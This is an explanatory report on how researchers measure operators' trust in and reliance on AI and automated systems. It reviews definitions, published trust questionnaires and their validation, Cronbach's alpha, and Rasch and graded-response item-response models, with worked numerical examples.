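# Measuring operators' trust in and reliance on AI systems: rating scales, item-response models and calibration

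## Trust, reliance and reliability: the basic terms

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines, and they have long asked how much operators should depend on automation. An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or acts on the output of an automated system as part of a task, such as a pilot flying with an autopilot or a security analyst working through alerts that an AI has labelled. Operators who depend on a system too much let its mistakes through, while those who depend on it too little reject correct output. To detect either problem, researchers ask operators how much they trust the system, record what they do with its output, and compare both with how often the system is right.

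Both failures have long been documented. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that studies of AI still cite for its definitions, describes an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

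Engineers use "reliability" to mean how dependably a system works, while psychologists use it to mean how consistently a questionnaire measures. In this report, "system reliability" means how often the AI is right, and "score consistency" means reliability in the psychologists' sense.

### Attitude, behaviour and property

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The situation matters because an operator who could check every output without effort, or who had nothing to lose from a wrong one, would not need to trust the agent.

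Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as accepting the AI's answer or leaving the autopilot engaged. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain that they took from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an analyst who has watched an AI label alerts correctly all week may come to feel that she can count on it, and that feeling is trust. She then decides to accept its labels this morning, and when she accepts them she relies on it. Her workload and her confidence in her own judgement also shape the intention, and a shortage of time can stop her from carrying it out. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

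The other much-cited definition, from management research, is in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Willingness lies further along the chain, close to intention, but stops short of action. For Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk only by acting on that willingness, and does so if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. They also assumed that the trustee has a will of its own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a chance on the rain but does not trust it. An AI system does not clearly meet this condition. Lee and See replied, for automation generally, that a machine has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, and that people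 may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially to machines that talk.

Lee and See preferred to define trust as an attitude because, if it meant intention or behaviour, a heavy workload that pushed an operator into using the automation would look like a rise in trust. *Trust Us*, which compares the two definitions, treats attitude and intention as successive steps, in which a person weighs the attitude against perceived risk and then forms the intention. This is probably the clearest reading, and it matters for questionnaires because an operator can sincerely agree that an AI is dependable and still disagree that she would act on its advice in an emergency. A scale that mixes the two kinds of statement produces a score somewhere between trust and an intention to rely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, used a 2002 scale of trusting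 beliefs and intentions and interpreted its scores as "subjective reliance".

Trustworthiness is whatever about a system would justify trusting it, whether or not the operator has noticed it. Mayer and colleagues, writing about people, divided it into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). In their model, trust depends on the trustor's perception of these qualities, which may be mistaken. Lee and See's counterparts for automation are performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is the easiest of the three to measure, usually as system reliability, but reliability is narrower than trustworthiness. For example, an AI that is right 95 times in 100 for reasons that will not hold next month deserves less trust than that rate alone would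 justify.

### Reliance without trust, trust without reliance

A person can behave trustingly without trusting. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, and they noted that a lack of alternatives can have the same effect. That second reason applies to many uses of AI. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students considered teaching assistants a better source but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent, and they readily used the AI despite doubting it. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight students' accounts of their own habits show that this happens,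 but not how common it is. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people also accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

Time pressure also seems to raise reliance. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with an AI's help, half the time under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete alignment), their reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence in their own estimates hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. This is suggestive at best, because the shift in reliance is small and confidence in one's own estimate is not the same as trust in the AI. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure also appeared to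 rely on the AI more, and their accuracy fell slightly.

Conversely, an operator may trust a system and still check it, perhaps because the rules require a second look or because one miss would be disastrous. In Drzakowski's simulated airport security task, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They could choose whether to use an automatic screener and, separately, whether to monitor it for errors, so they could do both. Checking often does come from distrust, though. A participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking alone therefore doesn't show whether an operator trusts the system.

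Trust and reliance are still related. In the same experiment, people with higher scores on the scale followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that ordinary chat logs preserve what users type next but show little of their private beliefs and later decisions.

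### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation: misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, as when operators fail to monitor the machine or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and a common cause is frequent false alarms. These often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches every fault and sounds wrongly on 1% of normal readings. If one reading in 1,000 is a fault, then 1,000 readings bring one true alarm and about ten false ones. Operators who learn to ignore such an alarm are responding reasonably to what they have seen, but they will also ignore the true one. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance.

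Misuse and disuse can have causes other than a wrong level of trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes that operators may not recognise that they can choose between doing the job manually and using the automation.

Researchers studying AI advice more often use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, and apply them to one decision at a time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both. The older pair of terms can also describe a standing practice, such as leaving an autopilot on. Such a practice can be sensible even though it sometimes ends badly, as Lee and See explicitly acknowledge for reliance on imperfect automation.

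### Trust in general and trust in one system

A person who reports trusting automation may be describing a lasting tendency to trust or a judgment of the specific system. Mayer and colleagues called the general tendency propensity to trust, and treated it as a stable trait that affects trust before the person has any information about the particular trustee. Their example of a measure was Julian Rotter's questionnaire, with items such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises", which is about parents in general. Trust in a particular system, by contrast, should depend on what that system does. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in another review titled *Trust in automation*, drew on 127 studies and divided the variation in trust into three layers: dispositional trust, which comes from the person's general tendencies, situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, and learned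 trust, which comes from experience with automation.

Even a question about trust in "this system" can be too broad, because operators may trust some parts of a system more than others. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent controllers. Mayer and colleagues made the same point about people, saying that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "trust them to do what?"

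A person's general disposition toward automation is a poor guide to how they will treat a particular machine. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation unexpectedly caught more of its failures in one condition than the other participants did (53.4% against 18.7%). In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 military aviators simultaneous flight-like tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Aviators with a stronger general propensity to trust technology also reported more trust in this automation, but neither measure predicted how much they used it. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires but does not prove that trust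 has no effect.

### Rating items and latent variables

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They usually measure it with a graded rating item, which is a statement such as "I can depend on this system" that operators rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ratings are ordered, but moving from 1 to 2 may not take the same change in trust as moving from 4 to 5, and two operators with the same level of trust may give different ratings. Answers to a single item also reflect things other than trust, such as how the operator interprets the word "depend".

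Razin and Feigh's (2023) review of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found that single items are still common. Longer questionnaires give the operator several related statements, on the assumption that the answers share a common cause. Psychologists call this cause a latent variable because it cannot be observed and must be inferred from several responses. If operators who call a system dependable also tend to call it accurate and feel at ease using it, a latent level of trust would explain why these answers go together. Item-response models use equations to calculate the probability of each answer from the person's latent level and the properties of the item. Researchers disagree about whether a single latent variable is enough and whether distrust is just a low level of trust.

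### An example with 200 alerts

Suppose an operator has to decide whether each of 200 alerts points to a real problem, and an AI also gives an answer for each one. Working alone, the operator would be right on 140 alerts, or 70%. The AI is more accurate overall, but its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of alert.

| Kind of alert | Number | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
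| Routine | 120 | 114 | 6 | 95% |
| Unusual | 80 | 46 | 34 | 57.5% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The AI's overall accuracy of 80% describes neither kind of alert. It is nearly always right on routine alerts but only slightly better than chance on unusual ones, where it makes 34 of its 40 errors. An operator who accepted every answer would get 160 right, 20 more than alone. Because the judgements are yes-or-no, exactly one of the two is correct when the operator and the AI disagree. To get more than 160 right, the operator therefore has to overrule more of the AI's wrong answers than its right ones. We can't tell from the operator's score of 140 whether they could do that, because we don't know how many of those correct judgements fall on alerts that the AI gets wrong.

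Rating items measure how much the operator trusts the AI, and the answer might be a 4 out of 5. Reliance is measured by counting behaviour, such as how often the operator gives up a first judgement when the AI disagrees. Comparing either one with the AI's reliability takes further assumptions, since a trust rating of 4 out of 5 is not equivalent to 80% reliability. Lee and See divide the fit of trust into calibration, resolution and specificity, which are roughly whether trust matches the AI's capability, how sharply it follows differences in capability, and whether it attaches to the right function at the right time.

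An operator who accepts the AI's answer on all 120 routine alerts accepts six wrong answers, and each counts as over-reliance if judged case by case. But if nothing distinguishes those six beforehand, accepting all 120 may well be the best policy available. Accepting every answer on the 80 unusual alerts would let through 34 errors, so an operator with any skill of their own has good reason to check the AI's answers there.

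## What trust questionnaires ask and how well they are built

Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust*, gathered 46 trust questionnaires, with 626 items in all, from research on automation, online shopping and relations between people. The 27 on automation range from a single item to 40. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, criticised the field because many researchers fall back on a few popular scales, some of them possibly flawed, and newcomers tend to write their own items without validating them. These custom measures are often a single question, such as "Do you trust this robot?", which hardly interrupts the task. But results from a question written for one study are hard to compare with those from other studies, and with only one answer per person, researchers can't check whether related questions would have drawn similar answers.

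### From item pool to score

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, followed the standard procedure to build a 16-item scale for lay people's trust in medical AI. They took candidate items from published theories, then ran an online survey and focus groups to find anything the theories had missed. Experts rated the items, and members of the public explained in interviews how they understood them. The team put the revised items in a survey with seven answer options. They then used statistics to test how many latent variables the answers reflected, whether the scores were consistent, and whether they were valid, meaning that evidence supports reading them as measures of trust.

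Researchers usually score a questionnaire by reversing the answers to negative items, so that a high number always means more trust, and then averaging all the answers. Suppose the operator in the alert example fills in the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which has answers from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of its statements express distrust, and the operator rates them 2, 1, 3, 4 and 2. Subtracting each rating from 8 gives 6, 7, 5, 4 and 6, a total of 28. The ratings for the seven positive statements are 5, 4, 4, 5, 6, 5 and 6, a total of 35. The trust score is 63 divided by 12, or 5.25. Averaging assumes that every step between neighbouring answers is the same size, an assumption that item-response models do not require.

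Most researchers report score consistency as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. When all items have the same variance, the formula reduces to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between pairs of items.

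### The general-purpose scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale is the most widely used, with statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". The researchers developed it from participants' judgements of how words related to trust and distrust, not from a theory. They grouped the words into clusters, then wrote statements for a trust cluster and a distrust cluster. They took trust and distrust to be opposite ends of one dimension, but Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues have since found two factors in the answers of 1,485 people.

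The weak point in Jian and colleagues' scale is the step from words to statements. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of scales used in research on human-robot interaction, check each scale against 13 criteria for sound construction, and this one met six. They found no account of how the words became statements, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements before publication. The original paper also does not define trust or report any evidence that the scores are consistent or valid. Later researchers had to supply that evidence when the scale was already widely used.

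Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) draws on two models of trust, Mayer and colleagues' and Lee and See's, and adopts Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Körber wrote 57 items and dropped 40 after an online study, for reasons such as a weak correlation with the other items or too much overlap in content. In the final version, operators rate how far they agree with 19 statements. The statements cover the system's competence, how understandable it is, its developers' intentions, the operator's familiarity with similar systems and general propensity to trust, and trust in the system itself. Examples are "The system reacts unpredictably" and "The developers take my well-being seriously".

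Körber's questionnaire met eight of the 13 criteria in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*. The reviewers noted that two of the 19 items were added after the analysis, and they judged that the items do not capture trust as Körber defined it. The wording supports this judgment, since only three items concern the operator's own trust or reliance. Someone who agrees with "I already know similar systems" has not expressed a willingness to be vulnerable. The separate groups of items are still useful because they can show whether an operator doubts the system's competence or its makers' motives.

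Ullman and Malle (2019) designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (*MDMT*) for rating robots, but also people. Respondents rate how well each of 16 words and short phrases fits the agent, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). Eight of them, such as "consistent" and "skilled", measure capacity trust, and the other eight, such as "principled" and "candid", measure moral trust. Capacity trust is divided into Reliable and Capable, and moral trust into Ethical and Sincere, with four items in each group. Alpha was 0.92 for both capacity groups, 0.81 for Ethical and 0.79 for Sincere. Respondents can also tick "Does Not Fit", which the researcher treats as a missing answer.

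The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) avoids moral vocabulary because many operators dislike statements that attribute intentions to simple machines. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) gave it nine statements, four on how well the operator understands the system and five on how well the system performs. They tested it on separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. The statements fell into the same two groups in both samples, and the scores predicted answers on related questionnaires.

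TOAST did less well when compared with people's actual choices. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), 294 online participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings with an automated helper that was right 90% or 60% of the time. TOAST scores at the end did not correlate with how much participants had come to rely on the helper. Part of the reason may be that TOAST combines understanding and performance in one score. An operator who knows that the alert AI fails on unusual alerts understands it well and should therefore trust it less on those alerts.

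Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, published in 2016 for robots, has a different answer format, in which respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be "dependable", "friendly" or "unresponsive". The full scale has 40 items and the short one 14, though the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) could identify only 11 of the 14 in Schaefer's paper. Not all of these percentages can be compared with an AI's accuracy, because a count of right answers doesn't measure, for example, how often the AI is friendly.

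### Testing the most-used scale on AI

Jian and colleagues wrote their scale for automation in general, long before people took advice from chatbots. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it on AI in four online studies with US participants. Instead of using an AI, each participant read a short story in which "you" had dealt with one before, and then rated their trust in it.

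Study 1, with 270 people, varied the AI's performance. In one story, an assistant on a comparison website recommended either a phone plan that suited the customer or one with poor reception and too little data. Study 2, with another 270 people, varied the AI's integrity, so the assistant either ranked plans by quality or secretly put paying providers first. Both studies also included a story about a self-driving car. The third story was about a medical diagnosis app in Study 1 and a flight-booking app in Study 2. Alpha for the 12 items was 0.94 in each study.

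McGrath and colleagues then looked for a shorter version. Answering twelve statements interrupts the work, so researchers usually administer them only once, at the end of a task, and cannot follow trust as it changes. The team compared the items on how strongly each correlated with the rest of the scale and with participants' intention to use the AI, and on how alpha and the average correlation between items changed when they left it out. The three items that most often did best were the statements about being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. The operator above rated these 5, 6 and 5, which gives a short score of 5.33, close to the full score of 5.25.

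The weakest item was "I am familiar with the system", which correlated only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale. This is unsurprising, because an operator who knows a bad AI well has to rate the item highly, which raises the trust score.

Studies 3 and 4, with 182 and 180 people, used only the phone-plan assistant. Half the participants answered the full scale and half the short one. In both studies, alpha was 0.95 for the full scale and 0.97 for the short one. The table shows the average trust score after the unfavourable and the favourable story, and the effect size d, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations.

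| Study | What varied | AI application | Items | Unfavourable | Favourable | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance | Self-driving car | 12 | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 |
| 1 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | 12 | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 |
| 1 | Performance | Medical diagnosis app | 12 | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Integrity | Self-driving car | 12 | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | 12 | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 |
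| 2 | Integrity | Flight-booking app | 12 | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | 12 | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | 3 | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | 12 | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | 3 | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

These are very large effects, and the short scale detected the difference at least as well as the long one. But the stories contrasted an AI that had failed the customer with one that had served them well, so almost any question about the AI would have separated the two. It is unknown whether three items would detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% in an AI that issues alerts.

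None of the short scale's three items mentions integrity, but McGrath and colleagues take Study 4 as evidence that the scale still responds to breaches of integrity. The study doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the assistant that hid its sponsorship in the story also left the customer with a plan that cost more than necessary. The lower scores could reflect the bad result as much as the concealment.

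The evidence on validity is mixed. Trust scores were mostly unrelated to participants' general tendency to trust other people. They rose with a general tendency to trust machines, though in Study 1 only when the AI had performed well. The strongest evidence is that trust scores predicted intention to use the AI. Across the four studies, statistical models that combined the trust score with demographics, both general tendencies and the version of the story explained 70% to 88% of the variation in intention, and the trust score was the strongest predictor in nearly all of the models.

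However, participants rated their intentions, on items such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", right after rating their trust. The item "I can trust the system" correlated between 0.81 and 0.92 with intention, and between 0.84 and 0.91 with the rest of its own scale. These ranges are so similar that there is little reason to think participants were separating trust from intention. McGrath and colleagues themselves call for studies that measure actual behaviour.

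### Why a high alpha is not enough

McGrath and colleagues also argue that the scale's high alpha suggests its items measure a similar construct. This common inference is weak because alpha rises with the number of items, even if they are only loosely related. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84.

A short scale can reach a high alpha if its items are near-synonyms. By the formula above, an alpha of 0.97 for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them. Respondents seem to have treated "confident", "reliable" and "trust" as nearly the same question, so asking all three gives a steadier score than asking one but covers little more of what trust involves.

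Alpha also does not show whether a scale measures one thing or two. For example, a 12-item scale might have seven trust items and five distrust items, with the distrust items reverse-scored as usual. If items of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and items of different kinds at only 0.3, the average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.49 and alpha is 0.92, so a researcher who looked only at alpha would miss the split.

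Even a scale that measures one thing may measure something other than trust. Ratings of whether an AI is pleasant, polite and well designed would probably correlate with one another too, as would ratings on any set of items that respondents answer from a general good impression. To show that a score reflects trust, researchers need evidence from outside the scale, such as scores falling when the system becomes less dependable even though operators like it as much as before.

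Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, repeat an argument that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness instead of trust. The item "The system is dependable" does express a belief about the system. In Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude shaped by such beliefs, so the beliefs and the attitude should usually go together. Consistency statistics therefore can't separate them.

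### Order, rewording and items that do not apply

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that answers to Jian and colleagues' scale skew positive. They counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. The layout may contribute, since all five distrust statements come before the seven trust statements and could influence the later answers. The uneven split can also raise scores slightly. A careless respondent who ticks 7 throughout scores 4.5 after the distrust items are reverse-scored, which is above the midpoint of 4. This skew is less of a problem when researchers compare two systems on the same scale than when they treat a score of 5 as proof that operators trust an AI.

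Researchers also change the scale to suit their studies. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undo its validation. In robot research, *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) reports that "the system has integrity" was changed to "the robot has integrity", and that seven answer options were reduced to five. Another item originally expressed a wish for a good way to keep an eye on "top management". Later researchers applied it to a system's route decisions, and Chita-Tegmark and colleagues themselves applied it to a robot's decisions. Changing a noun may be harmless, but evidence of how employees understood an item does not show that robot users understand it the same way.

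Some items make little sense for a machine, however they are worded. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues asked 78 people to imagine a robot that first leads them into the wrong room and then, when a fire alarm sounds, beckons them away from the exit sign. Each person rated the robot on one questionnaire and could mark any item as inapplicable to this robot or to robots in general. On a longer, 20-word version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure, respondents marked an average of 34.3% of the items in the sincere and ethical half as inapplicable to robots in general, compared with 6.7% in the capable and reliable half and none on Schaefer's scale. Nearly half of respondents said that "principled" could not apply to any robot. On Schaefer's scale, respondents instead marked 14.7% of the items as inapplicable to this particular robot, which could not, for example, communicate in words.

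Among those who did rate the awkward items, some agreed strongly that the robot was "genuine" because they could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, while others gave low ratings because robots have no feelings. Two people with the same opinion of the robot could therefore give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

In a second study, 126 people read either the fire story or one about a humanoid robot that promises not to sabotage them in a computer game and then sabotages them. With the humanoid robot, the share of sincere and ethical items marked as inapplicable to robots in general fell from 19.4% to 4.0%. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues therefore advise keeping such items but letting people mark them as inapplicable.

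Their second study also tested whether forcing people to answer distorts the overall score, and found no significant difference. In the fire story, the average for the sincere and ethical items was 4.03 out of 7 both with and without the extra options. Each group had only 30 to 35 people, so the study could have missed a small distortion. Individual answers are harder to interpret, because items that many people considered inapplicable drew more "neither disagree nor agree" answers and, on Schaefer's scale, more answers of 0%. The operator in the alert example gave a 4 to both "The system provides security" and "The system has integrity". If those answers meant "this doesn't apply", treating them as missing would raise the trust score from 5.25 to 5.5.

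### Scales for AI advice

Kopka and colleagues object to the general scales on similar grounds. A person who asks a language model about a symptom knows nothing about its developers or data, and can hardly judge whether it behaves "in an underhanded manner". The items in the TAIGHA scale therefore concern a single piece of AI-generated health advice. The ten items measure trust and distrust separately, each through expectations (that following the advice will help or harm) and feelings (such as reassurance or worry).

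The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate items from definitions that the researchers supplied. Software then removed items that were too similar or that did not group consistently with others, leaving 28. Ten experts rated these items for relevance, which cut the set to ten, and 30 lay people checked that the wording was clear. In the main test, 385 people in the UK each read a description of a medical problem and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They then saw AI advice, chose again and filled in the scale. Alpha was 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust. A four-item short form had alphas of 0.88 and 0.84, and its scores correlated at 0.96 with the full scale, partly because the full scale contains the same four items.

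Scores on the new scale were also more closely associated with reliance on the advice than scores on general trust scales were. This may be partly because Kopka and colleagues defined trust for the model as a "willingness to follow health advice from an AI", which is close to an intention to rely. Participants also rated their trust after making their final choice, when those who had followed the advice had a reason to say they trusted it.

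## Item-response models for graded trust ratings

Adding up or averaging questionnaire answers treats every step between neighbouring answers as equal and every item as equally demanding. Agreeing with "I would act on this AI's answer in an emergency" takes more trust than agreeing with "This AI is sometimes useful", but a point on either item adds the same amount to the total.

The size of the steps between ratings can affect which system looks more trusted. Suppose three analysts rate system A at 4, 4 and 4, and system B at 3, 3 and 5. System A has the higher average, 4 against 3.67. But if the step from 4 to 5 represents three times as much trust as each of the other steps, a 5 should count as 7, and system B averages 4.33. The answers are in the same order under both codings, so their order alone can't show which system the analysts trust more.

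Ratings are ordinal if only their order has meaning, interval if equal differences between numbers also reflect equal differences in trust, and ratio if, in addition, zero means no trust at all. Averages and effect sizes require at least the interval level, and a claim that operators trust one system twice as much as another requires the ratio level. In 2020, Wei, Bolton and Humphrey examined which level ratings of trust in automation reach.

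Item-response models place each operator at a level of latent trust, written θ (theta), and each item at one or more points on the same scale, instead of assigning fixed values to the answers. The probability of each answer depends on the distance between the operator's level and the item's points. Researchers estimate all these positions together, typically by finding the values that make the observed answers most likely. The zero point is a convention and often represents the average respondent.

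### The Rasch model and its two extensions

The simplest of these models, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for ability tests, applies to items with two answers:

P(agree) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here exp is the exponential function and b is the item's difficulty, the level of trust at which an operator is as likely to agree as to disagree. An operator whose trust is one unit above b agrees with probability 0.73. The word "difficulty" comes from ability testing, and the textbook chapter *The "New Psychometrics"* notes that some researchers who measure traits prefer "location". The Rasch model assumes that items differ only in difficulty, so the probability of agreement rises equally steeply with trust on every item.

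Andrich's rating scale model (1978) applies the same idea to each step between neighbouring answers. If the answers to item i run from 0 to m, so that ratings of 1 to 5 become 0 to 4, then for step k

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − bᵢ − τₖ

where ln is the natural logarithm, Pₖ is the probability of answer k, bᵢ is the overall difficulty of the item, and τₖ (tau) is how much harder or easier step k is than the item as a whole. The τ values are the same for every item. If moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes a large increase in trust on one item, the model assumes that it takes an equally large one on all the others. This is plausible when all the items have the same answer labels, but it may still be wrong.

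Masters's partial credit model (1982) drops that assumption and gives each item its own thresholds, written δᵢₖ (delta):

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δᵢₖ

The rating scale model is the special case in which δᵢₖ equals bᵢ + τₖ. In both models, a threshold is the level of trust at which two neighbouring answers are equally likely. The probability of answer x follows from adding up the steps below it:

Pₓ = exp(Sₓ) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₘ))

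where S₀ = 0 and Sₓ = (θ − δᵢ₁) + … + (θ − δᵢₓ). Suppose an item has thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1, and an operator's trust is 0.5. The sums are 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, which give the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of about 0.005, 0.06, 0.26, 0.42 and 0.26.

### Samejima's graded response model

Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, had already taken a different approach. The graded response model first calculates the probability Cₖ of giving answer k or any higher one, and then finds the probability of each single answer by subtraction:

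Cₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢₖ)))

Pₖ = Cₖ − Cₖ₊₁

C₀ is 1, because every answer is at least the lowest one, and Cₘ₊₁ is 0, because no answer is above the highest. The threshold bᵢₖ is the level of trust at which an operator has an even chance of giving answer k or higher to item i. The discrimination aᵢ measures how sharply answers to item i change as trust rises. According to the manual for Stata's *irt grm*, items can therefore differ in both difficulty and discrimination, which the Rasch models do not allow.

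If an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1, an operator whose trust is 0.5 is 2.5 above the first threshold. Multiplying that distance by the discrimination gives 3.75, so the probability of a rating of 2 or higher is 1 / (1 + exp(−3.75)), or 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.90 for 3 or higher, 0.68 for 4 or higher and 0.32 for 5. The probability of each rating is the probability of that rating or higher minus the probability of any higher rating, which gives about 0.02, 0.07, 0.23, 0.36 and 0.32 for the five ratings. Weighting each rating by its probability gives an expected rating of 3.88.

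The table repeats the calculation for four levels of trust, spaced one unit apart. Its last column gives the item's information, a measure of precision.

| Latent trust | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected rating | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 3.88 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 4.56 | 0.51 |
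| 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 4.88 | 0.19 |

Equal increases in trust produce progressively smaller increases in the rating, because operators near the top of the scale have fewer higher answers left to choose. The first unit of trust adds 0.88 to the expected rating, the second 0.67 and the third 0.32. A researcher who compared average ratings might conclude that a new interface did little for operators who already trusted the AI, even though it had raised their trust as much as everyone else's.

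The equal spacing of θ is partly an assumption. It follows from the S-shaped logistic curve in the equations. If the scale were stretched in some places and the curves changed to match, the model would fit the answers just as well. The models also assume that more trust always makes higher ratings more likely, which may not hold for moderate statements. An operator could disagree with "This AI is good enough for simple jobs" because she distrusts the AI or because she thinks it is good enough for hard jobs too. *The "New Psychometrics"* describes models in which agreement peaks at some level of the attitude and then falls, and says it is unclear which kind of model suits personality items.

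### When the raw total is enough

In the Rasch model and its two extensions, the raw total is a sufficient statistic for θ. Once researchers know an operator's total and the item thresholds, the pattern of answers tells them nothing more about that operator's trust. To see why, multiply the probabilities of all the operator's answers and take the logarithm:

θ × r − (sum of the thresholds passed) − (a term that does not depend on the answers)

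Here r is the total score. The trust level θ multiplies only r, so two operators with the same total have the same best estimate of θ, even if they agreed with different items.

The total score is no longer sufficient when items differ in discrimination. Suppose two yes-or-no items both have a threshold of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other of 0.5. One operator agrees only with the first item and another only with the second, so both have a total of 1. The most likely level of trust, θ, is about 0.86 for the first operator and −0.86 for the second, because an answer to the more discriminating item is stronger evidence. The Rasch model would put both at 0. In the graded response model, the total is not sufficient even if every item has the same discrimination, because the subtraction in the model's formula prevents θ from separating out as it does in the Rasch model.

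A total score that is a sufficient statistic for trust puts operators in the right order, but it is not an interval measure. A two-point difference near the top of the scale usually represents a larger difference in trust than a two-point difference in the middle.

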